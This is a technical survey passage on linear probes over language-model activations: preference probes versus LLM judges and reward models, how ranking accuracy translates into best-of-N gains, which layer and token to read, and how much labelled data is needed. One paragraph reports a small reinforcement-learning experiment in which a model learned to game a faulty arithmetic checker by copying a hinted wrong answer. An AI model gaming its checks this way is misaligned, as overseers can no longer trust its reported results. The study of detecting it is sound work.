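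*HSRM* also compared its reader with scores that need no training, such as the answer's total log-probability or its length. The best untrained score for each of 16 combinations of model and dataset came within 0.6 points of the trained reader on average. Choosing the best score after seeing the results favors the untrained scores, and no single score was best in every combination. Still, with a gap this small, a larger reader has little to gain on these benchmarks.

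## Probes trained on human preference, and whether their accuracy carries over to decoding

Most of the probes covered so far learned from labels that a program or another language model could supply. No program can check whether one story is better than another, so labels for that kind of judgment have to come from people, who often disagree. Q-Probe used human preference labels to improve a chat model's win rate. How often a probe ranks two texts as people did doesn't by itself show how much it helps a decoder.

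### How much preference a linear probe can read

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. A linear probe on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model, picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs. Choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time.

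The preference labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, cite an agreement rate of about 63% between its annotators and treat this as roughly the highest accuracy a probe can reach. The true ceiling could be higher, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If annotators all agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, no probe can match more than 63% of the labels. But if they disagree equally often on every pair, 63% agreement means that each annotator sides with the majority 75.5% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63), so a probe that always picked the majority's choice would match 75.5% of the labels.

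The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a larger evaluator that read both replies together, but the preferred reply always came first in that test. Rerunning the test gave 94.9%, and swapping the replies cut this to 19.2%, because the evaluator had mostly learned to favor the first reply. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy is 64.7%.

A linear probe without a constant can't have this bias, since

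w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

Any linear comparison of two replies scores each one separately and subtracts, which suits a decoder that needs one score per candidate. Kirin also trained two small neural networks. The one that scored each reply separately reached 64.9% accuracy, and the one that read both replies together reached 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.0 to 1.4 points, so scoring candidates one at a time seems to lose little accuracy.

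### Probes in place of prompted judges

Developers often ask a large language model which of two texts is better. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, read the preference from the model's activations instead. They show the model both texts followed by a sentence that names Choice 1 as better, then repeat the prompt with Choice 2, saving the final token's activation each time. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the two prompts share. They also subtract the average activation for each ending, which removes the difference between the words "1" and "2". A logistic regression on what remains predicts the human choice.

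A second version finds its direction without labels by taking the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Someone still has to decide which end means "better". On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, both versions had an F1 score of about 0.8 and beat prompting the same models. With 5,000 training examples per dataset, the supervised probes also beat versions of Gemma 2 that Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples.

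The supervised probes transferred less well to new tasks than the unsupervised ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, a supervised probe trained on ratings of news summaries had an F1 score of 0.78 at choosing the sensible ending of a short story. The unsupervised probe trained on the same summaries scored 0.99. Training on labels apparently makes the probe's direction more specific to the task the labels come from.

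These probes use as much compute as a prompted judge, because each pair takes two passes through the model. Comparing all 28 pairs among eight candidates would take 56 passes, and a knockout tournament would take 14. A probe that reads the activations computed during generation needs no extra passes.

*JudgeBreak* (2026), a benchmark from a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares probes with judges much more broadly. Its 95 settings cover creative writing, summarisation, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Linear probes on Qwen3-32B had a mean pairwise accuracy of 78.1%, against 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judging without examples. The probes won only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher mean depends on large margins in some settings.

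The probes had their largest lead on creative writing rated by experts. They were 96% accurate across 14 dimensions of quality, while reward models were 11–15% accurate and usually scored the worse text higher on every dimension. If each dimension counts as a setting, an 80-point gap on 14 of the 95 settings adds 12 points to the probes' average lead over those reward models, which is more than the entire lead.

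A scorer that is wrong 85–89% of the time is still useful, because reversing its choices makes it right 85–89% of the time. A few labels would be enough to show that the choices need reversing. On these texts, the probes would beat a reversed reward model by 7 to 11 points instead of 80. The finding still matters for anyone who uses such a reward model without reversing it, because best-of-N would then pick the writing that experts like least.

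The probes were also trained on labels for each task, an advantage the reward models and the unaided GPT-5.4 judge lacked. A GPT-5.4 judge whose prompt had been tuned with DSPy, a tool that searches for better prompts, was a fairer comparison. It narrowed the gap on some tasks, but its judgments still depended on the order of the texts, and it trailed the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks. Every method did poorly where annotators disagreed. None exceeded 57% accuracy on creativity ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, or on cross-cultural preferences from the PRISM dataset.

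The problem persists with stronger judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The model's figure comes from only 92 pairs, so its standard error is about 5 points.

### Labelling new pairs for fine-tuning

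Galatolo and Beloucif fit a linear preference probe to at most 500 labelled pairs, use it to label up to 50,000 more, and fine-tune the language model on the result. The probe affects generation through the model's fine-tuned weights, so producing an answer takes no more computation than usual.

The probes matched 57–62% of the labels on HH-RLHF. Prompting the models to judge the pairs themselves matched at most 51.2%, even with Qwen3-14B. On Nectar, a dataset with clearer differences, prompting was more accurate than probing for larger models. Qwen3-14B judged 89.9% of the pairs correctly, while the probes reached between 75% and 78%. Probing therefore helps most when the model is small or can't state the preference when prompted.

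With 500 labels for each method, DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO directly on the 500 pairs for four of five models. For Qwen3-14B, the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, preferred the probe-trained version in 47.0% of comparisons and the version trained directly on the pairs in 28.6%. The probe-trained version also had a clear lead for Llama-3.2-3B, but its leads for the other two models were small enough to be chance.

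Labels that are right 60% of the time can still be useful in bulk. If the errors are random, they shrink the average update to the weights to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its size and leave the noise about the same. A label's value scales with the square of that factor, so 50,000 such labels are worth roughly 50,000 × 0.04 = 2,000 clean ones. This is close to Galatolo and Beloucif's result, in which DPO on the original labels overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. But a probe's errors are not random, and the fine-tuned model may learn them along with the preference.

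DPO with probe labels lost to a model trained on all 50,000 original labels in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat DPO with random labels in 13. The paper's results were more favorable with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. IPO with probe labels often matched or beat training on the original labels. But on Nectar and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, it lost to IPO with random labels in all ten combinations, so IPO's wins over full labelling are weak evidence that the probe's labels were good.

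### What people prefer and what the model chooses

A probe could also learn its direction from the model's own choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and let it pick one to complete. From these choices the study gave each task a utility μ, such that

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same part as the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model. A linear probe then learned to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task's prompt. On new tasks its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities, and it predicted which of two tasks the model would choose 77% of the time.

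That figure is close to *JudgeBreak*'s 78.1%, but the two kinds of probe would steer a decoder differently. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. Those choices may reflect its training, and a decoder that favors fiction would not help someone with a tax question. The Gemma probe also can't rank different answers to the same prompt, because it reads the activation before the model starts to answer.

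The model's preferences also change with its instructions. When a system prompt said that the model loved or hated a subject such as cheese, its choices and the probe's scores shifted together (a correlation of 0.95 on tasks about that subject). Results for role-playing were less consistent. The probe still predicted the choices of a persona devoted to beauty (0.73) but failed on a sadist (−0.16), whose favourite tasks were the harmful ones. What people want from an answer doesn't depend on the model's role, so a probe for human preference needs testing under different system prompts, in case its direction partly follows that role.

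Human preferences and a model's trained preferences can also conflict. Galatolo and Beloucif compared activations for chosen and rejected replies in PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many backgrounds. The average activations for chosen and rejected replies were clearly separate in a pretrained model, but much closer or no longer separate after instruction and preference training. On standard preference datasets, the same training moved the averages further apart. The pretrained model may therefore be the better source of activations for an audience with unusual preferences.

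### What ranking accuracy is worth in best-of-N

A judge's overall accuracy, like an AUC pooled over many questions, can overstate how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer captured 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

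Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the ratings. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare answers directly removed most ties and, in choices between two answers, raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy because they contained a deliberately bad answer. A probe outputs a continuous number, so it almost never ties, which is a practical advantage over a judge that gives marks out of 100.

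A simple model shows what a given pairwise accuracy should be worth. Suppose that among answers to one prompt, scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected quality of an answer is then ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Best-of-N therefore gains ρ times as much as a perfect choice, whatever the value of N. The pairwise accuracy is

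1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which gives the following conversions:

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| 55% | 16% |
| 61.5% | 35% |
| 70.1% | 59% |
| 78.1% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% |

Under this model, Kirin's linear probe would capture about a third of the possible gain and *JudgeBreak*'s average probe about three quarters. Both estimates assume that the test pairs resemble the decoder's candidates. Preference datasets often pair answers from different models, whereas a decoder chooses among samples from one model, which are more alike and harder to rank. Noisy labels, by contrast, make a probe look less accurate than it is. The normal distribution also leaves out the rare, badly overrated answers that make best-of-N results worse at large N.

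This applies only if accuracy is measured among answers to the same prompt. Yudin compared two ways of training a probe to choose among four answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each of eight layers, the probe takes the mean, the standard deviation and the final token's activation, and compresses each to 256 numbers, giving 8 × 3 × 256 = 6,144 inputs. One version is a logistic regression on whether each answer is correct, and the other learns to score correct answers above wrong ones for the same question. The logistic regression could have the higher AUC and still select worse answers, as expected from Q-Probe's account of ranking prompts and ranking answers.

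On TriviaQA, the pairwise probe selected a correct answer 56.4% of the time, against 51.3% for a majority vote. On MATH with four candidates, its lead over the vote was 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0 over three runs, so it may not be an improvement. Yudin also reports that the probe selected a correct answer on 91.2% of the TriviaQA questions with at least one correct candidate. This figure overstates the probe's skill because it includes questions where all four candidates are correct and any choice succeeds.

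### Guiding every token

A reward model's accuracy can be completely unrelated to decoding results when its reward guides each token. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested reward models that learn an individual user's taste from a few examples. They used the decoder ARGS, which adds a reward to each candidate token's log-probability. They measured both the reward model's pairwise accuracy and how often the combined score of reward and log-probability ranked the preferred text higher.

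Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of methods by reward model accuracy matches their ranking by combined score, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. On a dataset of summaries, τ lay between 0.08 and 0.31, so the more accurate of two reward models also had the better combined score in only 54–65% of comparisons. On PRISM, the method with the best combined score had a reward model 9.5 points less accurate than the most accurate one.

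To see whether the generated text improved, Rezk and colleagues built a test that compares model-written titles for researchers' abstracts with the real titles. When reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points guided a 7-billion-parameter generator, the titles had almost the same word overlap with the real ones, with ROUGE-1 scores of 45.9 to 46.0. Showing the generator some of the researcher's earlier titles, without any reward model, gave 48.9. This method also did best with the 3-billion-parameter generator, while reward guidance helped only the two smaller generators.

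Across methods, reward-model accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 (τ between −0.11 and −0.15). With about ten methods, chance can easily move τ by 0.25, so these values can't rule out a modest positive relationship. Decoding with very different reward models produced nearly identical titles, which is stronger evidence that accuracy doesn't carry over to decoding.

The way the preference pairs were built may explain much of the result. Each rejected title belonged to a different abstract on a similar topic. A reward model can learn to reject such titles by checking whether they fit the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style. Nearly every title that the generator writes for an abstract will fit it, so such a reward model is little help in choosing among them during decoding.

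Training on finished texts is probably part of the problem too, because Rashid and colleagues proved that it leaves the scores of unfinished texts unconstrained. It can't be the whole problem, because GenARM, a reward model designed to guide single tokens, did no better. GenARM scored text it had guided above unguided text at least 99.8% of the time, so a reward model's scores are useless for evaluating text that it guided.

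Rezk and colleagues studied fine-tuned reward models rather than probes, and they dismissed best-of-N as too slow for personalised text. Their results provide little evidence about choosing among whole answers, where the scorer performs the same task it was trained on. For token-level guidance, the results are a good reason to compare the finished texts using a measure other than the guide's own scores.

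### When a check of the text is enough

Even a probe that selects well may be unnecessary if a simple program can find the same thing in the text. For example, a small reinforcement-learning experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer, which the prompt included as a hint. The model soon learned to copy the hint. A linear probe recognised copied answers with an AUC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time. Before the model wrote anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no early warning. A probe might have been more useful if the model had learned to disguise the copying, but this never happened when the checker also required visible working.

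In preference data, the equivalent of the string match is usually length. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which is designed so that the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, and probes on their activations were right 84.6% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer was right 79.9% of the time. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the probes detected something besides these features, but the features accounted for a large part of the probes' lead over the judges' verdicts.

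The table gives a length score, which measures how well length alone predicts the human label, and the percentage accuracy of the verdicts and probes. The verdicts are averaged over both orders of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length score | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
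| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend probing where the length score is high, because verdicts are unreliable there. But the same numbers also support the objection, since the probes gain most where a rule about length would gain most, and on RewardBench 2 such a rule might well beat them. Where length predicts nothing, the probes are about as good as the verdicts or slightly worse. They also had no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time, which is how a decoder normally uses a scorer.

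In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four finished answers to logic questions and was right on 34 of the 39 questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. A selector that saw only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line was right on 35. Most of these questions included an answer with no readable conclusion, and avoiding that answer was often enough to pick a correct one. In a second set, where every answer had a readable conclusion, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, a difference too small to settle which is better.

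The objection holds when a program can measure the property from the finished text with little compute. It is weaker for judgements that no known rule captures. On HH-RLHF, a regression on length and the overall size of the activations reached 52.9% accuracy, 8.6 points below Kirin's linear probe. For Gemma's task preferences, predictions from a standard text embedding had a correlation of 0.35 with the utilities of tasks on topics left out of training, compared with 0.82 for the probe's predictions.

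In the logic experiments, a fine-tuned language model that read the first 48 tokens of each answer predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. The probe's advantage over a simple rule therefore doesn't show that the information exists only in the activations. The probe may still be the better choice for saving compute.

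## Which layer and which token to read

A 32-layer model produces 16,000 activations for a 500-token answer, and many linear probes read only one of them. The systems covered so far differ widely in which layer and token they read, and their tests give conflicting results on how much the choice matters.

| System | Model and number of layers | Layers read | What the probe predicts | Effect of changing the layers |
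|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Probe | Code-LLaMA-7B, 32 | 26 | Correct program | Not reported |
| SWIFT | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | All, plus the input to the first | Correct answer | 74.5% accuracy with four layers, 74.6% with all |
| LiLaVe | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | 17, 25, 29, 31 and 32 | Correct answer | No clear difference in AUC |
| ThoughtProbe | Mistral-7B, 32 | The best three | Step-by-step style | 38.18% accuracy on GSM8K with the best three, 13.75% with the worst three |
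| FPCG | Four models, 24 to 64 | One, about four fifths of the way through | Future behaviour | Not reported for the probe |

Li and colleagues justify Q-Probe's use of layer 26 only in a footnote, where they say that probes usually do best at an intermediate layer. They cite a 2019 paper on reading the grammatical structure of sentences, which is a very different task from predicting whether a program will pass its tests.

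In their list of settings for FPCG, Kortukov and colleagues give layer 25 of 32 for DeepSeek-8B, 32 of 40 for Qwen3-14B, 20 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b and 50 of 64 for QwQ-32B. These layers are all 78% to 83% of the way through the model, like Q-Probe's layer. But the main text gives layer 25 for Qwen3-14B, which is only 63% of the way through. The prediction tests may have used layer 25 and the steering tests layer 32. For DeepSeek-8B, the main text and the list of settings give layer 25 for the probe and 15 for activation steering, but one figure caption swaps the two.

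Kortukov and colleagues report searching over layers only for activation steering. In three of the four models, they chose a layer about halfway through. A steering vector added near the end can affect only the few layers that remain, but this limit doesn't apply to a probe reading a late layer.

In a preliminary test for SWIFT, Guo and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of a solution, kept the 50 directions along which these averages varied most, and fitted a linear classifier. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer. They later trained SWIFT on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 alone, a selection from earlier work on detecting false statements. This removed almost 90% of the parameters and hardly changed the average accuracy over three mathematics datasets.

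On MATH with the same generator, SWIFT averaged 59.1% when it read all layers and 58.3% when it read four. The logit version, which comes close to reading the last layer alone, averaged only 54.8%, so the four-layer result doesn't show that any single layer would be enough.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of layers compared. LiLaVe's five layers and SWIFT's four all lie at or past the model's midpoint. Later layers are similar because each only adds to the residual stream. ThoughtProbe's three worst layers could come from anywhere in the model, but they were probably shallow, because Wang and Xu found that the probes on Mistral-7B improved from shallow to deep layers. All three results make sense if early layers are poor and later ones are similar.

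SWIFT's preliminary test doesn't fit this account, since even the early layers reached 80%. Averaging over tokens may explain why. In the first few layers, an activation contains little beyond the identity of its own token, so a single activation carries almost no information about the solution. But an average over hundreds of tokens still reflects which words and symbols the solution contains, and therefore its topic and perhaps its difficulty. Because the test pooled solutions to many problems, that information could be enough to predict correctness fairly well. ThoughtProbe doesn't have it, because it reads only the last token of each segment.

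Using the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yudin found that the signal was spread across the layers for factual recall but concentrated in the final third for mathematics. Yudin's preferred probe is trained by comparing answers to the same question, so it can't use topic or difficulty to tell them apart. Early layers may therefore be enough to recognise easy problems, while later layers may be needed to tell a right solution from a wrong one. A layer-by-layer test on answers to the same question would settle this. Yudin also found that one probe trained on both kinds of question could match the specialised ones, so a probe that reads several layers may not need a different set of layers for each subject.

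The best layer also depends on what the probe predicts. Several studies train probes to tell true statements from false ones, which is a different task from predicting whether a model's own reasoning will succeed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers across its models and datasets. In *DePass* (2025), accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers of Llama and Qwen models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) selected layer 33 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. That is 41% of the way through, about half the relative depth that Q-Probe and FPCG use, so the advice to read an intermediate layer covers a wide range of depths.

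LiLaVe compares layers by how well their probes classify, while ThoughtProbe compares them by the accuracy of a search that uses probe scores to select at three levels and then to choose an answer. Repeated selection magnifies differences between probes. Suppose a probe on a good layer keeps a correct solution 90% of the time at each level, and a probe on a poor layer keeps it 60% of the time. After three levels, the correct solution survives 73% of the time with the good layer and 22% with the poor one.

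Two layers with similar AUCs may not be equally good at selecting answers, because one could overrate a few wrong answers more than the other. LiLaVe's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.93 on five benchmarks, but with many samples, its best-of-N selection was less accurate than a plain majority vote. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that overrated wrong answers may be the cause.

The exact size of ThoughtProbe's effect is uncertain. Wang and Xu write that the best layers improved GSM8K accuracy by about 30% on average for each model, but in their table the average gap between the best and worst layers is 22 points for Mistral-7B, 9 for Gemma-2-2B and 11 for Phi-1.5. A relative improvement of 30% doesn't fit either, because the best layers' average accuracy is at least double the worst layers' for every model.

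Probing a bad layer can also be worse than using no probe. On SVAMP, Mistral-7B scored 25.76% with probes on the three worst layers and 52.66% with greedy decoding. But comparing the best and worst layers exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters in practice, since even a rough check on held-out data should rule out the worst ones.

### Residual stream, attention output or feed-forward output

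A probe can also read the output of one part of a layer before it is added to the residual stream. Wang and Xu compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, using the three best layers for each. The table gives some of the search accuracies in percent.

| Model and dataset | Residual stream | Attention output | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 38.18 | 34.57 | 35.21 |
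| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 61.33 | 34.65 | 35.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 17.41 | 20.62 | 15.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MAWPS | 47.64 | 63.86 | 48.55 |
| Phi-1.5, GSM8K | 14.14 | 37.38 | 15.41 |
| Phi-1.5, SVAMP | 43.39 | 45.66 | 34.43 |

With logistic regression, attention outputs did better than the residual stream on all four arithmetic datasets for Gemma and Phi, but worse on all four for Mistral. Which one does better can also depend on the classifier. When Wang and Xu used a support vector machine, another linear classifier, the residual stream was ahead for Gemma on GSM8K, by 19.91% to 18.41%.

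An attention output contains only what one layer has brought in from earlier tokens, while the residual stream mixes this with everything other layers have added. A recent signal might therefore be easier for a probe to detect in the attention output. But this doesn't explain why the residual-stream probes for Gemma and Phi got better and worse from layer to layer, since neighbouring layers share most of their content.

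The way Wang and Xu fitted the probes may be responsible, because they used the same learning rate and number of training passes for every layer. Activations can differ greatly in size between layers, so settings that work at one layer can leave the probe at another poorly fitted. Rescaling the activations before fitting is a simple precaution, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested it among other options.

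For Phi's feed-forward outputs, the support vector machine's accuracy is exactly 1.00 point higher than logistic regression's on all four datasets. Four identical differences are unlikely to occur by chance, so the smaller gaps in the table may not be reliable.

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) covers every layer compactly by recording two numbers for each attention and feed-forward output, the length of the vector and how much that vector raises the logit of the token the model wrote. A 32-layer model yields 128 numbers per token, compared with the 135,168 that SWIFT reads. The study also uses full hidden states from just one layer, which it chooses by testing the layers on validation data.

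### Which token

To see where in an answer the signal lies, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate set of boosted trees for each of LiLaVe's five layers at each of 64 positions, the first 32 and last 32 tokens of an answer. The AUC was above chance even at the very first tokens, especially on MATH, but it was higher near the end, so LiLaVe reads only the last 16 tokens.

The signal at the first token probably comes mostly from the question, because different answers to one question often begin similarly. The last tokens had a particularly clear advantage on a set of simple linear equations, where the questions are similar to one another. Piotrowski and colleagues propose using the early signal to guide decoding as the model writes, but this would work only if the signal also distinguishes continuations of the same text.

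The last token of a text is often a full stop or an end marker. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes both before running the model, so that the last activation belongs to the answer. The answer's tokens are harder to find when it sits in the middle of a long reply. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) has a language model copy out the exact answer, then finds it in the reply and considers four tokens: the one before the answer, the answer's first and last tokens, and the one after it. Using a language model to extract the answer from every candidate during decoding would lose some of the probe's speed, unless the answer has a fixed format that a simple program can find.

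A probe that guides decoding has to work before the answer appears. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's solutions to MATH problems and applied it at the end of each paragraph. The probe could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written that answer, and it became more accurate as the paragraphs got closer to the answer.

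*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also found an early signal. Among 412 answers that had not stated a result within 48 tokens, a probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But only 45 of those answers were wrong, and the AUC pools answers to 165 questions. When the study compared two answers to the same question, the probe seemed mostly to detect which one was closer to finishing.

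Reading more tokens may help more than reading more layers. *Tracing the Traces* measured how far a model's hidden states moved between the start and end of its reasoning, and how directly they moved towards their final state. These measures predicted accuracy better than comparisons between layers did. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* evaluated a probe at every token and found that the curve of its scores, including the trend and volatility, distinguished future behaviours better than a single reading. A system that chooses among finished answers can use the whole curve, but one that scores unfinished text has only the curve so far.

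### Predicting a correct answer and causing one

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) followed the signal through a whole chain of reasoning and tested whether using it could improve that reasoning. They trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters from scratch on an arithmetic game. The model gets six numbers and must combine them two at a time to reach a target. It writes down each calculation and the numbers that remain, and it can return to an earlier state. It gives a correct final expression 71% of the time.

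The model was small enough for the researchers to test every layer, every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) and many token positions. They used two labels, one for whether the final expression is correct and one for whether the current numbers can still reach the target without backtracking. For example, if 8 and 75 are left and the target is 600, multiplying them reaches the target, but adding them leaves only 83, which can't reach it.

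On 16,114 held-out solutions, linear probes predicted the final result better than chance from early on. Their AUC dipped slightly, then rose steadily to about 0.94 by the end. The curves were similar for attention heads, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, though attention heads lagged slightly at the start and end. The AUC still rose when Nwadike and colleagues excluded solutions that backtracked more than eight times.

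The high value at the end is less useful than it sounds, because by then the text shows whether the model has reached the target, and a program could check it. Position on the curves is also measured as a fraction of the finished text, which a decoder can't know while the model is still writing.

The label for dead ends may also have a problem. Nwadike and colleagues give 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as an example of numbers that can't reach 425, but they can, since 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This may only be a slip in the example, and it doesn't affect the label for the final expression.

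They then added vectors to the activations to see whether the model would solve more problems. They tried the probe's weights, the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect solutions, and a vector optimised directly to make a correct final expression more probable. None helped consistently. In tests on attention heads with 256 problems each, the difference of averages at best corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, while the optimised vector at best corrected five and spoiled three. Adding the probe's weights at all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at more points in the text mainly spoiled more answers.

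These directions predict correctness, but there is no good evidence that they cause it. The vectors did change solution length and how often the model backtracked, among other things. A small benefit also remains possible, because a net gain of two answers in 256 is 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for reading and steering differ can't fully explain the failure, since the directly optimised vector didn't work reliably either.

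The same probes might still work for selection, where a score only has to predict which text is better. Nwadike and colleagues did not test this, and we can't infer which layer to read in a large language model from a four-layer model trained on one game.

### How to choose a layer

Since the best layer varies with the model, the task and the token, the safest approach is to test several on the task at hand:

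1. Have the model write several answers to each prompt, using the same settings as the decoder. Piotrowski and colleagues tested LiLaVe on GSM8K answers sampled at a temperature of 1.1. Its AUC was 0.910 when the training answers used the same temperature and 0.882 when they used 0.2.
2. Divide the prompts into three sets, for fitting the probes, choosing a layer and the final test. All answers to one prompt belong in the same set, and so do near-duplicate prompts. Nwadike and colleagues kept all problems with the same target together, because problems that differ in one number can have the same solution.
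3. Fit a probe at every fourth or fifth layer, then look more closely around the best ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested every fifth layer with activations averaged over tokens, kept the best five, and only then compared other ways of reading the tokens. That order could miss a layer that works best with the last token, so it is better to try both from the start.
4. Compare the layers by how often they rank the better of two answers to the same prompt higher, or by the accuracy of the full decoder, and not by an AUC pooled over prompts.
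5. If several layers do about equally well, combine them by averaging their probes' scores or joining their activations. This makes the result less dependent on one choice, and a linear probe on four layers is still very small.
6. Fix every setting and run the complete decoder once on the third set, alongside greedy decoding and, where answers are short enough to compare, a majority vote. The winning layer's score on the second set is partly luck, so the result on fresh prompts is the one to report.

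## How many labelled examples a probe needs

FPCG learned each behaviour from 100 prompts, while LiLaVe used 1,000 questions per dataset and SWIFT used 6,000. Thousands of prompts are easy to split into separate sets for fitting a probe, choosing its layer and testing it, but splitting only 100 makes each set very small.

### How accuracy grows with the training set

Q-Probe has the clearest results for small training sets. Li and colleagues trained it on random subsets of the 464 MBPP programming problems, drawing ten subsets of each size. With the policy-gradient loss, accuracy was about 0.40 with 50 problems and 0.46 with all 464. A single random sample scores 0.29, so training on 50 problems gave about two thirds of the gain from training on all 464. Compared with greedy decoding, which scores 0.38, it gave only a quarter of the gain.

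The linear probe's win rate on human preferences levelled off at about 40,000 pairs, a fifth of the 200,336 available. The smallest training set had about 10,000 pairs, so these results don't show how a probe would do with a few hundred. Probes with two or three layers did worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). They made 150 passes through the data whatever its size, so the deeper probes might have done better with less training. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), two-layer and linear probes did about equally well when trained on 1,531 to 7,473 questions.

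Guo and colleagues found that SWIFT's accuracy, averaged over datasets and generators, was still rising at 6,000 questions. SWIFT has far more weights than a probe on one layer, so it probably needs more data.

Piotrowski and colleagues report no such curve for LiLaVe, but they compare it with two text reward models trained on more than 250,000 examples each. LiLaVe learned from 5,000 answers per dataset. LiLaVe's AUC averaged 0.86 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.82 and 0.87 for the reward models, but it had the advantage of training on the generator's own answers to similar questions.

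### Why the number of prompts matters most

These training sets are hard to compare because their sizes are in different units. LiLaVe uses 1,000 questions and 5,000 answers to them. It takes activations from 16 tokens per answer at five layers, for a total of 400,000 activations. Activations from one answer share most of their content and have the same label, so they add much less information than activations from new questions would.

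A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much less. If n prompts supply m items each, and two items from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As m grows, this approaches n/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, text from the same prompts is never equivalent to more than 2n independent examples, however much of it there is. The table uses ρ = 0.5 for illustration and assumes 40 sentences per response for FPCG.

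| System | Prompts | Labelled items per prompt | Total items | Effective size at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPCG | 100 | 400 sentences | 40,000 | 200 |
| Q-Probe, programming | 464 | 200 programs | 92,800 | 920 |
| LiLaVe | 1,000 | 400 activations | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| SWIFT | 6,000 | 8 answers | 48,000 | 10,700 |

LiLaVe has more than eight times as many items as SWIFT but a much smaller effective size. The formula is exact only for estimating an average, and the true correlations are unknown. The formula also understates how much extra answers help when the loss compares answers to the same prompt, as the policy-gradient loss does, because the comparison cancels much of what those answers share.

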